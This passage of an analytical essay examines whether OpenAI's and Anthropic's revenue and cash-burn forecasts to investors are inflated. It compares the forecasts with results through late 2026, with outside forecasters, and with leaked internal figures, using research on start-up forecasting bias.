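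| All SPAC companies, median | $191 billion |
| Retail start-ups, five years ahead | $194 billion |

Kawasaki's rule is plainly wrong for Anthropic, which booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The biotechnology correction would put its 2028 revenue at roughly the 2026 level, which is possible only if growth stops almost immediately.

None of these groups closely resembles an AI lab. Anthropic's forecast for 2028 requires its revenue to double in each of the next two years. That growth would put it in the fastest-growing quarter of the SPAC companies, which projected growth of at least 83% a year and had the worst forecasts. But Anthropic's revenue is about 75 times the average in the slowest-growing quarter, where forecasts were much better. Dambra and his co-authors couldn't separate the effects of size and growth by matching similar companies, because too few had both high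 revenue and high projected growth.

The labs' forecasts may be less biased than a typical start-up's, because the labs have real customers and can afford professional forecasters. A survey that Bloom and colleagues cite found that 45% of American companies with at least 500 employees had such forecasters, compared with only 7% of those with fewer than ten. But in Bloom's own sample, larger businesses made more accurate forecasts and were no less optimistic on average. Few of those businesses were large by the standards of an AI lab, so this finding may not apply to the labs.

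Much of the labs' value, like that of the biotechnology companies, lies in research and unfinished products, which outsiders struggle to assess. A forecast for 2028 also reaches further ahead than the one-year figures behind the smaller corrections. A 20% discount therefore looks more like a minimum than a best guess, though the evidence is too thin to support a precise number.

A single discount also doesn't account for how much companies differ. Collewaert warns in *Founders are more cautious in their financial forecasts for investors than non-founders* that investors who apply a standard discount may be quite inaccurate themselves. Among American businesses that answered Bloom's survey at least eight times, the most pessimistic tenth had average errors of −37% or lower, and the most optimistic tenth 51% or higher. Owners were also too sure of their forecasts, since 39% of the results fell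 outside the range between their lowest and highest forecasts. An investor who cuts a $200 billion forecast to $164 billion corrects for average bias but doesn't make the forecast less uncertain.

It is also hard to learn about the labs' bias from their results, because OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the same market. If demand for AI is lower than expected, both will probably miss their forecasts even if the forecasts were honest, so two misses would be little more informative than one.

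A company's past forecasts only partly predict how optimistic its next one will be. In Bloom's data, an owner whose last forecast was 40 percentage points more optimistic than other people's was only about 10 points more optimistic the next time. After four such forecasts in a row, the expected gap was about 21 points.

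## How have the labs' past forecasts compared with their results?

OpenAI and Anthropic have met or beaten nearly every annual revenue forecast that outsiders can check, sometimes with revenue several times the forecast. This is unusual, because start-ups and companies that went public through SPACs usually sold less than they forecast. But the labs' record only includes forecasts made up to two years ahead, and their forecasts for 2028 and later have not yet been tested.

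TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts it at about $1 billion in 2023. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In the table, a plus sign means revenue exceeded the forecast, and the percentage is the gap divided by the forecast.

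| Lab | Forecast reported | Period | Case | Measure | Forecast ($ billion) | Result ($ billion) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dec 2022 | 2023 | Not stated | Revenue | 0.2 | About 1 | About +400% |
| OpenAI | Dec 2022 | 2024 | Not stated | Revenue | 1 | 3.7 | +270% |
| OpenAI | Sept 2024 | 2024 | Not stated | Revenue | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0% |
| OpenAI | Sept 2024 | 2025 | Not stated | Revenue | 11.6 | 13.07 | +13% |
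| OpenAI | Early 2025 | 2025 | Not stated | Revenue | 12.7 | 13.07 | +3% |
| OpenAI | Early 2025 | 2026 | Not stated | Revenue | 29 | About 34.5 (estimate) | About +19% |
| OpenAI | Third quarter 2025 | 2026 | Not stated | Revenue | 30 | About 34.5 (estimate) | About +15% |
| Anthropic | Feb 2025 | 2025 | Base | Revenue | 2.2 | 4.6 | +109% |
| Anthropic | Feb 2025 | 2025 | Upside | Revenue | 3.7 | 4.6 | +24% |
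| Anthropic | Nov 2025 | 2025 | Upside | Revenue | 4.7 | 4.6 | −2% |
| Anthropic | Oct 2025 | End of 2025 | Not stated | Run rate | 9 | About 9 | About 0% |
| Anthropic | Nov 2025 | 2026 | Upside | Revenue | 15.2 | 33.2 in nine months | At least +118% |
| Anthropic | Early 2026 | 2026 | "As much as" | Revenue | 18 | 33.2 in nine months | At least +84% |
| Anthropic | Oct 2025 | End of 2026 | "As much as" | Run rate | 26 | 65 in July | Not comparable yet |
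| Anthropic | Apr 2026 | End of 2026 | Conservative, and main projection | Run rate | 28 and 32 | 65 in July | Not comparable yet |

The 2026 estimate for OpenAI is the roughly $22 billion it had booked by the end of September plus one quarter at an annual run rate of $50 billion. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's forecasts counted partner sales the same way as its results, so those two percentages are rough. The last two rows have no percentage because a July run rate can't show whether Anthropic will meet a December forecast, though it would have to lose about half its sales to miss either one.

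These comparisons are easy to get wrong by mixing measures. SiliconANGLE (2024) mentioned OpenAI's original forecast of $200 million in sales for 2023 alongside its run rate of $1.6 billion at the end of that year. A reader could conclude that OpenAI had earned eight times its forecast, when its revenue for the year was about five times the forecast.

The table leaves out xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, because there are no similarly reliable figures for it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that xAI's revenue run rate was still below $1 billion a year before SpaceX acquired it.

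### OpenAI: one huge surprise, then smaller ones

Dastin, Hu and Dave (2022) reported OpenAI's forecasts for 2023 and 2024 just after ChatGPT came out, when the company was about to finish 2022 with revenue of $28 million. The 2023 forecast of $200 million meant growing sevenfold in a year, and an outsider could reasonably have suspected it was inflated. OpenAI didn't start selling ChatGPT subscriptions until February 2023, but by August the company was taking in about $80 million a month. Fortune (2023) reported that this was more than OpenAI had led its shareholders to expect.

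Later forecasts were much closer. According to documents described by Fortune (2024), OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024. That was exactly right, but two-thirds of the year had already passed when it made the forecast. Revenue for 2025 was harder to predict, and OpenAI beat its forecast of $11.6 billion by 13%.

OpenAI's forecast of its total revenue for 2025 was only 3% off, partly because one product made up for another. Early that year, it expected about $8 billion from ChatGPT subscriptions and $3 billion from agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. By the third quarter, it expected about $10 billion from subscriptions and $1 billion from agents, according to a later forecast published by The Decoder. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks* reports that OpenAI also cut $26 billion from its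 longer-term forecast for agents. OpenAI therefore understood its market less well than the accuracy of its total suggests.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said on a podcast in autumn 2025 that OpenAI had exceeded every business plan he had seen (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports*). He had probably seen more of OpenAI's plans than any reporter, because Microsoft was a leading investor in the company, and the revenue figures broadly support his claim. But he had an interest in saying so, and he was appearing alongside Altman on a show whose host had just asked how OpenAI could afford $1.4 trillion of commitments. Companies also sometimes write business plans that they expect to beat.

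The accuracy of a revenue claim can depend on which measure the speaker means. When the host put OpenAI's revenue at $13 billion a year, Altman replied, "We're doing well more revenue than that." OpenAI went on to book $13.07 billion for 2025, so he was wrong about the calendar year. He was probably right about the run rate, which had reached $13 billion in August and passed $20 billion by the end of the year.

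### Anthropic: beating the upside case

In February 2025, Anthropic's base case was revenue of $2.2 billion that year and $12 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* (2025). The Information reported an upside case of $3.7 billion and $34.5 billion for the same years. A month later, it described the base case as the most likely outcome. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was more than twice the base case and about a quarter higher than the upside case.

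Anthropic's base case required rapid growth. The company started 2025 with a run rate of about $1 billion, and to book $2.2 billion in revenue that year with steady monthly growth, it had to roughly quadruple that rate by December. But it had been growing even faster. In a statement that appears in Euronext's copy of Wang's report, the company said its run rate grew more than tenfold in each of the three years to early 2026. Another tenfold year would have produced revenue of about $3.9 billion, close to the upside case. Anthropic therefore presented a sharp slowdown as the most likely outcome and growth at roughly its previous pace as the upside.

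Anthropic underestimated its growth again in 2026, this time by a wider margin. In mid-December 2025, it projected a run rate of $32 billion for the end of 2026, with $28 billion as a conservative goal. The Information reported that the run rate had passed $30 billion by April. According to The Information, Anthropic had also forecast revenue of up to $18 billion for all of 2026. It booked $17 billion in the third quarter alone.

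### The cost forecasts were much worse

A company can forecast sales cautiously and still give investors too hopeful a plan if it underestimates its costs. OpenAI has repeatedly raised its forecasts of cash burn, the amount by which its spending exceeds the money coming in. The yearly figures in The Decoder add up to an expected burn for 2025 to 2029 of about $34 billion as of early 2025, about $116 billion by the third quarter of 2025, and about $226 billion by early 2026.

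OpenAI's forecast of its 2026 cash burn rose from $8 billion to $17 billion and then to $25 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) gives a later, unverified figure of $45 billion. Higher demand may explain some of the increase, since a lab that sells more AI must also pay for more computing. But OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2026 rose by only about $6 billion, from $29 billion to $35 billion, while its expected burn rose by $37 billion if the unverified figure is correct.

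In all three sets of figures, OpenAI expected to take in about $40 billion more than it spent in 2030. This could be sincere, because the revenue it expected that year had also risen. But managers could also have decided to show a profit in 2030 first and then fitted the earlier years' figures to it.

Anthropic's cash forecast may have been too pessimistic. Early in 2026, the company moved the year it expected to stop burning cash from 2027 to 2028. Nolan reports that its operations then brought in $3.9 billion more than they used in the first half of 2026. That result may not be comparable with the forecast, which might also subtract spending on equipment.

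### How the distant figures grew

Since nobody can test the forecasts for later years, the only available evidence is how the labs have revised them.

| Lab | Year | Successive forecasts, by date reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2027 | $54 billion (early 2025), $60 billion (third quarter 2025), about $105 billion (autumn 2026) | Untested |
| OpenAI | 2028 | $86 billion (early 2025), $100 billion (third quarter 2025) | Untested |
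| OpenAI | 2029 | $100 billion (September 2024), $125 billion (early 2025), $145 billion (third quarter 2025) | Untested |
| OpenAI | 2030 | $200 billion (third quarter 2025), more than $280 billion (February 2026) | Untested |
| Anthropic | 2027 | Base $12 billion and upside $34.5 billion (February 2025), upside $38.9 billion (November 2025), $55 billion, case unclear (early 2026) | Untested |
| Anthropic | 2028 | Upside $70 billion (November 2025), $190 billion to $200 billion, case unclear (August 2026) | Untested |

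Anthropic raised its upside case at every revision. If managers state their average expectation, they shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise it, because it already allows for any good news they expect. Over a long enough record, their upward and downward revisions should roughly cancel out. An upside case should usually come down over time, since the favourable scenario mostly doesn't happen. Anthropic's repeated increases suggest that it was too cautious at first, that it had a run of good surprises, or that it became more willing to inflate its forecasts.

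Anthropic raised its 2028 revenue forecast from $70 billion in November 2025 to $195 billion in August 2026, but its sales grew even faster. The first forecast was almost eight times its run rate at the end of 2025, while the second was three times its run rate in July 2026. The $195 billion forecast, which bankers later used to price the shares, was therefore less ambitious relative to the company's size. Reaching it required revenue to grow about 1.8-fold a year, compared with about 2.3-fold for the earlier forecast.

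Outsiders don't know whether the later forecast, from August, was a base case or an optimistic one, which weakens the comparison. The Information described the $70 billion as revenue in Anthropic's most optimistic forecast. A month later, Fortune (2025) changed the measure from revenue to run rate, writing that the company had told investors its run rate could reach $70 billion. If the August figure was a base case, Anthropic raised its expectations by more than the two numbers suggest.

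In early 2026, OpenAI raised its revenue forecast most for 2030, the most distant year. Muppidi and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*, report that the company raised its revenue outlook for the next five years by about 27%, or $144 billion, from its forecasts in the third quarter of 2025. The 2030 forecast rose by at least $80 billion, or 40%, which leaves an increase of at most 19% for the other four years combined. The largest increase was therefore in the forecast investors will have to wait longest to check, although faster expected growth would also raise the last year most.

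The revision became public when OpenAI was close to finishing the first part of a funding round of more than $100 billion (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). Its revenue run rate had also grown from roughly $6 billion to more than $20 billion in the preceding year, so managers had a good business reason to raise the forecast as well as a fundraising motive.

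### Did outsiders forecast any better?

So far, independent forecasters with no shares to sell have not clearly been more accurate than the labs, though they should have been if the labs had been inflating their forecasts.

In May 2025 the forecasting firm FutureSearch predicted that OpenAI's run rate in mid-2027 would be $39 billion (its median forecast), with an 80% chance of it being between $11 billion and $70 billion. OpenAI was then forecasting revenue of $54 billion for 2027. The two forecasts are roughly comparable, since a steadily growing company's run rate in the middle of a year is close to its revenue for the whole year. OpenAI's run rate had already reached about $50 billion by autumn 2026, and would have to fall by more than a fifth to match FutureSearch's median.

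In the median scenario of FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), there were no AI software engineers by mid-2027, and agents brought in only $3.7 billion a year. OpenAI expected about $10 billion from agents in 2027. You and Bye suggest that agents that write software caused the jump in AI revenue in 2026, so FutureSearch's forecasters seem to have underrated the kind of product that mattered most. OpenAI's managers may have known more about what was coming, or they may have made a hopeful guess that turned out well. FutureSearch did give a range, which OpenAI's reported forecasts lacked.

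In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, forecast OpenAI's revenue by extrapolating from its past growth. OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown 3.2-fold a year since the end of 2023 and was $13 billion in August, so Epoch judged it on track to exceed $20 billion by the end of the year, which it did.

Extrapolating the same growth further ahead gives a less accurate forecast. It would have put OpenAI's run rate at about $61 billion by the end of November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that it was about $50 billion. Multiplying OpenAI's 2025 revenue by 3.2 would have given about $42 billion for 2026, and the likely result is 17% below that. OpenAI's own forecast of $30 billion was too low by a similar percentage. Growth slowed, as its managers expected, but by less than they thought it would.

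Extrapolating Anthropic's past growth would have given a more accurate estimate of its 2026 revenue than the company's own forecast. If its run rate had grown tenfold again that year, it would have booked about $35 billion in revenue. Anthropic forecast no more than $18 billion and is on course for about $50 billion.

### Faster than any company before

The labs' forecasts looked implausible by historical standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws* reports that Epoch AI found only seven American companies in the past fifty years that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales within ten years. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, taking seven years each, and Google took ten. OpenAI forecast that it would take about three, which meant growing by about 115% a year, compared with 39% for Tesla and Meta.

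You and Bye calculate that the two labs' combined run rate roughly tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Given this growth, an investor who concluded from the earlier evidence that OpenAI's forecast was a sales pitch seems to have judged too quickly.

Anthropic has since moved through the first part of this range very quickly. Quarterly figures from Fortune (2026) and the company's filing imply that its trailing twelve-month revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of March 2026 to about $35 billion six months later. Gross accounting inflates the total somewhat, but the growth would still be unusually fast after any plausible correction.

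Rapid early growth does not always continue. The vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy both reached $10 billion in annual revenue quickly, and neither has passed $40 billion. Both labs forecast revenue well above $40 billion for 2027 and beyond.

### What beating a forecast shows

When a lab sells more than it forecast, outsiders can rule out that it inflated the forecast beyond what it could sell, but they still don't know whether its managers believed the forecast. For example, Anthropic's managers could have privately expected $3 billion in revenue for 2025, shown investors an upside case of $3.7 billion that they thought was out of reach, and then been surprised when revenue reached $4.6 billion.

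Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to forecast 25% more revenue than it expects, exactly what it expects, or 20% less. Suppose also that actual revenue has about a two-thirds chance of landing within a factor of 1.5 of what managers expect. The lab then has a 29% chance of beating a padded forecast, a 50% chance of beating an honest one and a 71% chance of beating a cautious one. After seeing the lab beat one forecast, the outsider should lower the probability of padding from 33% to 19%, raise that of deliberate caution from 33% to 47%, and leave that of honesty at 33%.

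One of Anthropic's quarterly results is consistent with deliberately cautious forecasting. The company booked $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, after telling investors to expect at least $10.9 billion.

The much larger error in the forecast for all of 2026 looks more like an honest mistake. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If managers had secretly expected sales to reach three times their forecast, they would have had good reason to reserve the cheaper capacity in advance. But they may have been unable to get it, or unwilling to risk paying for capacity they didn't need.

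Luck is harder to exclude because the labs' successes aren't independent of one another. The table of past forecasts has fifteen rows, but two events, the popularity of ChatGPT in 2023 and the spread of coding agents in 2026, explain much of what it shows. Anthropic also grew partly by overtaking OpenAI. And the two labs are the winners in their field. According to You and Bye, every other company dedicated to developing models had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026.

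In July 2025, The Information argued that the labs' growth meant outsiders had to take their projections for the next couple of years seriously. That argument has held up well, but it doesn't extend to 2030. To reach $280 billion in revenue that year, OpenAI would have to grow by about 62% a year from its run rate at the end of November 2026.

Anthropic's revenue needs to grow by about 15% a quarter from the third quarter of 2026 to reach $195 billion in 2028. It grew by 47% in that quarter, down from 144% in the quarter before. Growth could slow a great deal more and revenue would still reach $195 billion. But if the growth rate kept shrinking by the same proportion every quarter, revenue would level off at about $21 billion a quarter and total only about $84 billion in 2028.

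## Do the labs' internal forecasts differ from those shown to investors?

Leaks in 2026 revealed several internal goals that OpenAI had missed. None of these leaks shows that managers gave investors a forecast they didn't believe. Only one internal figure covers roughly the same period as a figure given to investors, and the two agree almost exactly if they refer to dates a month apart.

To find a gap, an outsider needs an internal forecast and one shown to investors that cover the same period, use the same definition of revenue, and date from about the same time. Reporters have rarely had both.

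### The goals OpenAI missed in early 2026

On 27 April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets that year, after losing ground to Anthropic among programmers and business customers. OpenAI had also missed an internal goal of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. It had 900 million by February, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that the Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

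The Journal also reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had told other company leaders she was worried that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough. Altman and Friar called the report "ridiculous" in a joint statement to Reuters, carried by The Standard, and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". A spokesman, Steve Sharpe, called it "clickbait".

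Neither response contradicts the claim that OpenAI missed its goals. The joint statement also doesn't rule out the reported worry, because Friar could agree with Altman about buying computing capacity and still worry about paying for it. If she thought there was an 80% chance that revenue would cover the contracts, she would expect OpenAI to pay its bills but still have good reason to raise the 20% chance of a shortfall with her colleagues. Her reported worry is therefore weak evidence that she disbelieved the forecasts OpenAI gave investors.

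The Journal also reported that Friar had told colleagues OpenAI wasn't ready to go public in 2026 and that she preferred 2027. By December the company had moved its listing to 2027. That makes the reporting on her views more credible, though it doesn't show what revenue she expected.

It also isn't clear what kind of goals OpenAI missed. *OpenAI's bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Munster's objection that the company might have missed its own projections or only more aggressive stretch targets, and that the Journal didn't report by how much. Munster's investment firm owns a stake in OpenAI, so he had a reason to play down the story, but his objection is fair.

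OpenAI's forecast to investors, about $30 billion of revenue in 2026, offers a rough way to check. If the run rate started the year at $20 billion and grew by a constant percentage each month, it would have to reach about $26 billion by the end of April and about $43 billion by the end of December to produce that much revenue. The Next Web put the actual run rate at about $25 billion when the Journal's story came out. So OpenAI was close to the path investors had reason to expect while it was missing goals it had set for itself.

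This suggests the internal goals were higher than the forecast shown to investors, the opposite of what we would expect if the forecast were a fundraising strategy. The numbers are too rough to be sure, since rounding would hide a monthly miss of 3% or 4%. But OpenAI is on course to beat the $30 billion forecast by about 15%, so that forecast was not too high, whatever goals it missed in the spring.

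Investors might still have wanted to hear about the misses. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March, when sales were behind its own plan, and buyers who saw only an annual forecast wouldn't have known this. OpenAI may well have told them, because investors putting in that much money can ask for monthly sales. Shares in SoftBank, OpenAI's largest investor, fell nearly 10% after the Journal's story, which shows that SoftBank's shareholders learned something from it, but its managers could have known about the misses for weeks.

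### $70 billion or $50 billion?

The confusion in the autumn was about OpenAI's current revenue, not a forecast. On 29 September, Axios's *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion, citing sources familiar with its finances. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the figure at close to $50 billion at the end of September. The newspaper based its report on documents that OpenAI's financial backers had received, according to *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* in Hürriyet Daily News.

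News organisations then gave conflicting accounts of where the $70 billion had come from. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) collects several of them.

| Outlet | Origin of the figure of about $70 billion | Who told the outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | OpenAI had signalled it to investors earlier, at a separate event | A person familiar with the matter |
| Financial Times | OpenAI's investors were trying to produce a direct comparison with Anthropic | Not stated |
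| CNN | It did not come from OpenAI | A source familiar with the documents |
| The Information | One investor estimated it after hearing from Friar how fast revenue had grown | A person with knowledge of the communications |
| Axios | Somebody "grossed up" OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method, because investors wanted a comparison | Unnamed sources |
| CNBC | It counted gross revenue from partners, to make comparison with Anthropic easier | A person familiar with the matter |

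The accounts differ most on whether anyone at OpenAI gave investors the higher figure, $70 billion. Reuters' source thought someone had, but CNN's source denied it. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, which carries the Reuters story, describes the $50 billion as less than OpenAI had signalled, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) also treats the $70 billion as the company's earlier indication. The Axios and CNBC explanations fit either version, because they describe the method without making clear who did the calculation.

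Reports from six outlets don't count as six independent sources, because one person may have briefed several of them. Hürriyet Daily News describes the explanation given to CNBC as an apparent pushback, so that explanation probably came from someone who wanted to defend OpenAI.

The accounting explanation is plausible in principle, because Anthropic counts partner sales gross and OpenAI counts some of them net, but it does not easily explain a gap of $20 billion. Moving from net to gross adds back only the money that partners keep. If customers paid $70 billion and OpenAI received $50 billion, partners would have kept 29% of the sales they handled if every sale went through a partner, and 57% if only half did.

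The gap would make more sense if the calculation included everything that customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, pay for OpenAI's models. OpenAI used to receive revenue from those sales but stopped around April, when the two companies changed their agreement, according to the person who spoke to The Information. Including those sales would show how much people spend on OpenAI's technology, but it would be a poor comparison with Anthropic, which does get a share of its cloud sales.

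The Information's account needs only a mistake in arithmetic. Friar had said that the run rate grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Earlier press reports had put it above $40 billion in mid-August. An investor who multiplied $40 billion by 1.7 would get $68 billion, which is the figure CNBC reported. But Friar's 70% started in June, not August. If the run rate was $50 billion at the end of September, it was about $29 billion at the end of June and, with steady growth, about $38 billion in mid-August. The investor would have counted six weeks of growth twice. (The $40 billion also included some of the lapsed Microsoft revenue, which may account for the remaining $2 billion.)

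This reconstruction is a guess, but the growth rates support it. Mills's first story gave growth of more than 70% overall and more than 100% for business customers. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI had cited growth of 77% and 107%, alongside the $50 billion figure. Mills's sources seem to have had the company's real growth rates but a revenue figure from somewhere else. The match isn't conclusive, because gross revenue could have grown at the same pace as net revenue.

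Neither explanation requires a false statement by OpenAI. A manager who gave investors a gross figure and called it gross would pass the labelling test, and an investor's miscalculation isn't a company statement. Reuters' version would be more troubling if a manager had said $70 billion without explaining the method. Even then, the misstatement would concern past sales, which investors can check, and would be little evidence of what managers expected for 2028.

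OpenAI seems to have left the higher figure uncorrected. The Information reported that the company did not dispute the earlier figures, and for nine days the public number was 40% above the one in OpenAI's own documents. OpenAI was then seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Prospective investors received the lower figure, though perhaps not long before the press did. People trading shares in OpenAI's suppliers had only the press reports, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing capacity to AI companies, fell 8% on the day the lower figure came out.

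### The forecast for the end of 2026

On 9 October, a day after the Financial Times story, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. People familiar with the matter said OpenAI had shared this forecast with investors in the funding talks, and that growth in sales to businesses accounted for most of it. *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* (Rao, 2026), a Semafor article, presented the forecast as a response to the previous day's alarm.

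The $70 billion forecast for December was presumably for net run rate, whereas the disputed September figure, also about $70 billion, was gross. If OpenAI's gross run rate was already almost $70 billion in September, a gross forecast would have meant almost no growth by December. The forecast makes sense as a net figure because the net run rate in September was $50 billion.

The Wall Street Journal's December report of a shortfall of nearly 20% implies an internal figure of about $62 billion. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the "nearly 20%" figure to a single source.

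Investors had therefore heard $70 billion while managers were apparently working with $62 billion. An outsider could easily conclude that OpenAI had padded the investor-facing figure by 13%. But the $70 billion was for the end of December, and the Journal was comparing the internal outlook with sales in November. To grow from $50 billion to $70 billion in three months, the run rate has to rise by about 12% a month. After two months it would be:

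$50 billion × 1.4^(2/3) ≈ $62.6 billion

If a finance team believed the forecast given to investors and spread the growth evenly over the quarter, it would have expected almost exactly the internal figure that the Journal's source described.

However, the source may have meant a different date. The News International's retelling refers to an outlook for the fourth quarter, which could mean the run rate at the end of the quarter or the average over the quarter.

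| If the internal figure of about $62 billion was for | Run rate on the way to $70 billion | Internal figure by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The end of November | $62.6 billion | About the same |
| The fourth quarter on average | $59.4 billion | About 4% higher |
| The end of December | $70 billion | About 11% lower |

Only the last reading leaves the kind of gap we would expect if the targets were a fundraising strategy, and even then OpenAI might have lowered its internal outlook after giving investors the higher figure. The Journal's sources blamed the flat sales largely on the disappointing reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. If managers made the higher forecast before they knew how customers would react to the model, they could have believed the $70 billion figure in early October and the $62 billion figure some weeks later.

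Small differences in definition could also explain part of an 11% gap. According to Landymore, OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products, based on recent usage. When sales are growing by 12% a month, a run rate that uses the whole month's sales is about 5% lower than one that uses only the last day's, so two teams in the same company could differ by that much without disagreeing about the business.

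OpenAI also gave investors a less ambitious forecast of $35 billion for the full year, which reached the press in early December. That forecast implied nearly $13 billion in fourth-quarter revenue, whereas steady growth from a run rate of $50 billion to one of $70 billion would have produced nearly $15 billion. The two forecasts are consistent only if OpenAI expected almost all the growth to come at the very end of the year. OpenAI probably gave the $35 billion figure later, which would mean it lowered its forecast to investors as its sales flattened.

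OpenAI's statements to investors in November, when the funding round was still open, matter more than its statements in October. Managers can follow sales daily, so they must have noticed the lack of growth well before reporters did. By the end of November, reaching $70 billion would have required 40% growth in a single month. A manager who repeated the October forecast to an investor at that point could hardly have believed it.

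### Why internal figures aren't pure belief either

People inside a company can have reasons to state numbers they don't expect, even in internal forecasts, so the gap between those forecasts and the ones shown to investors doesn't reliably measure how much the investor figures are padded. The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Paying People to Lie* (2003) that tying managers' pay to budget targets encourages them to misstate what they expect while negotiating a target and to manipulate their results once they have one.

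Suppose a sales manager at an AI lab expects to sell $10 billion next year. The manager gets no bonus for selling less than 80% of the target, and the bonus stops growing at 120%. If the target were $8.3 billion, selling $10 billion would earn the largest bonus, so the manager tells the finance team that the market looks difficult. The finance team has heard this before, so it proposes $11 billion. They settle on $9.5 billion, which goes into the budget even though neither side thinks it is the most likely result.

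The bonus also affects the results. A manager who reaches 120% of the target in November gains by leaving the next contract until January. One who is at 78% in December has a reason to offer discounts to anyone who signs by year-end. A missed monthly target might therefore reflect when staff chose to close deals as well as customer demand.

Managers who need resources have the opposite incentive, to forecast high, because computing capacity is expensive and a team that forecasts large sales has a better claim to it. A manager who argued for a target of $8.3 billion during budgeting might promise $12 billion when requesting chips. OpenAI's early-2025 forecast of $3 billion from agents, which it later cut to about $1 billion, could have started as a pitch for computing capacity, but it could equally have been an honest mistake about a new product.

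Executives also set stretch goals for staff, as in the earlier example of a lab whose sales goal was above its forecast. OpenAI's goal of one billion weekly users looks like a stretch goal, because a finance team would seldom forecast such a round number. Missing it by 10% wouldn't show that OpenAI's managers had misjudged demand.

These habits make the difference between two leaked figures hard to read. It equals the padding in the investor-facing figure minus the padding in the internal one, and outsiders see neither amount. In each of these three imaginary labs, managers expect revenue of $60 billion:

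| Lab's practice | Internal figure | Investor-facing figure | Apparent gap | Actual padding for investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious budget, honest pitch | $52 billion | $60 billion | $8 billion | None |
| Stretch goal, same figure in the pitch | $70 billion | $70 billion | None | $10 billion |
| Higher stretch goal, milder pitch | $75 billion | $66 billion | −$9 billion | $6 billion |

If both figures leaked, the first lab would look dishonest, although it told investors exactly what it expected, and the other two would look honest. OpenAI's matching figures for the end of 2026 could come from a lab like the second, whose managers used $70 billion to motivate staff and attract money but privately expected less. If the monthly targets missed in the spring were higher than the forecast shown to investors, they could fit a lab like the third, or one that set ambitious goals for its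 staff and gave investors its honest expectation.

Managers also know that their internal numbers may get out. OpenAI's have reached the Journal at least twice in 2026, and investors who get far enough in a lawsuit can demand a company's forecasts. A cautious executive might therefore use the same figure in the internal plan and the investor presentation, and voice any doubts only in conversation. The Journal reported that Friar had told colleagues about her worries, and its story did not depend on a lower forecast from her.

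### Anthropic

Anthropic's leaked forecasts for 2027 and 2028 were figures for investors, and no internal figures for the same years came out with them. This rules out a comparison like the one between OpenAI's $62 billion and $70 billion, and there is no basis for saying that Anthropic's internal outlook was lower than the $190 billion to $200 billion its bankers used.

The closest thing to evidence of a gap between internal and investor forecasts is Anthropic's two projected run rates for the end of 2026, $28 billion and $32 billion. Managers evidently used more than one number for the same date, but the choice would have mattered little to an investor, since sales soon far exceeded both.

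The lack of a comparable leak from Anthropic is only weak evidence that its internal forecasts match those it shows investors. Employees and investors have more reason to talk about internal goals when a company misses them, and Anthropic's sales far exceeded its forecasts for most of 2026.

### What would prove a gap

The best evidence would be a forecast that a lab's finance team gave the board and a presentation that the same lab gave investors within a few days of it. Both would have to cover the same period, count partner sales the same way and specify whether their figures are booked revenue or a run rate. Both would also have to label their scenarios, because a base case shown to the board will naturally be lower than an upside case shown to investors.

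For OpenAI, the most useful comparison would be between the investor presentation and the board's forecast from the second half of November 2026. If the presentation still gave $70 billion for the end of the year while the forecast gave $52 billion, different dates or definitions couldn't explain the gap. OpenAI's eventual public filing is unlikely to include either document. The filing should include quarterly revenue, which would show how weak the fourth quarter was but not when managers realised it.

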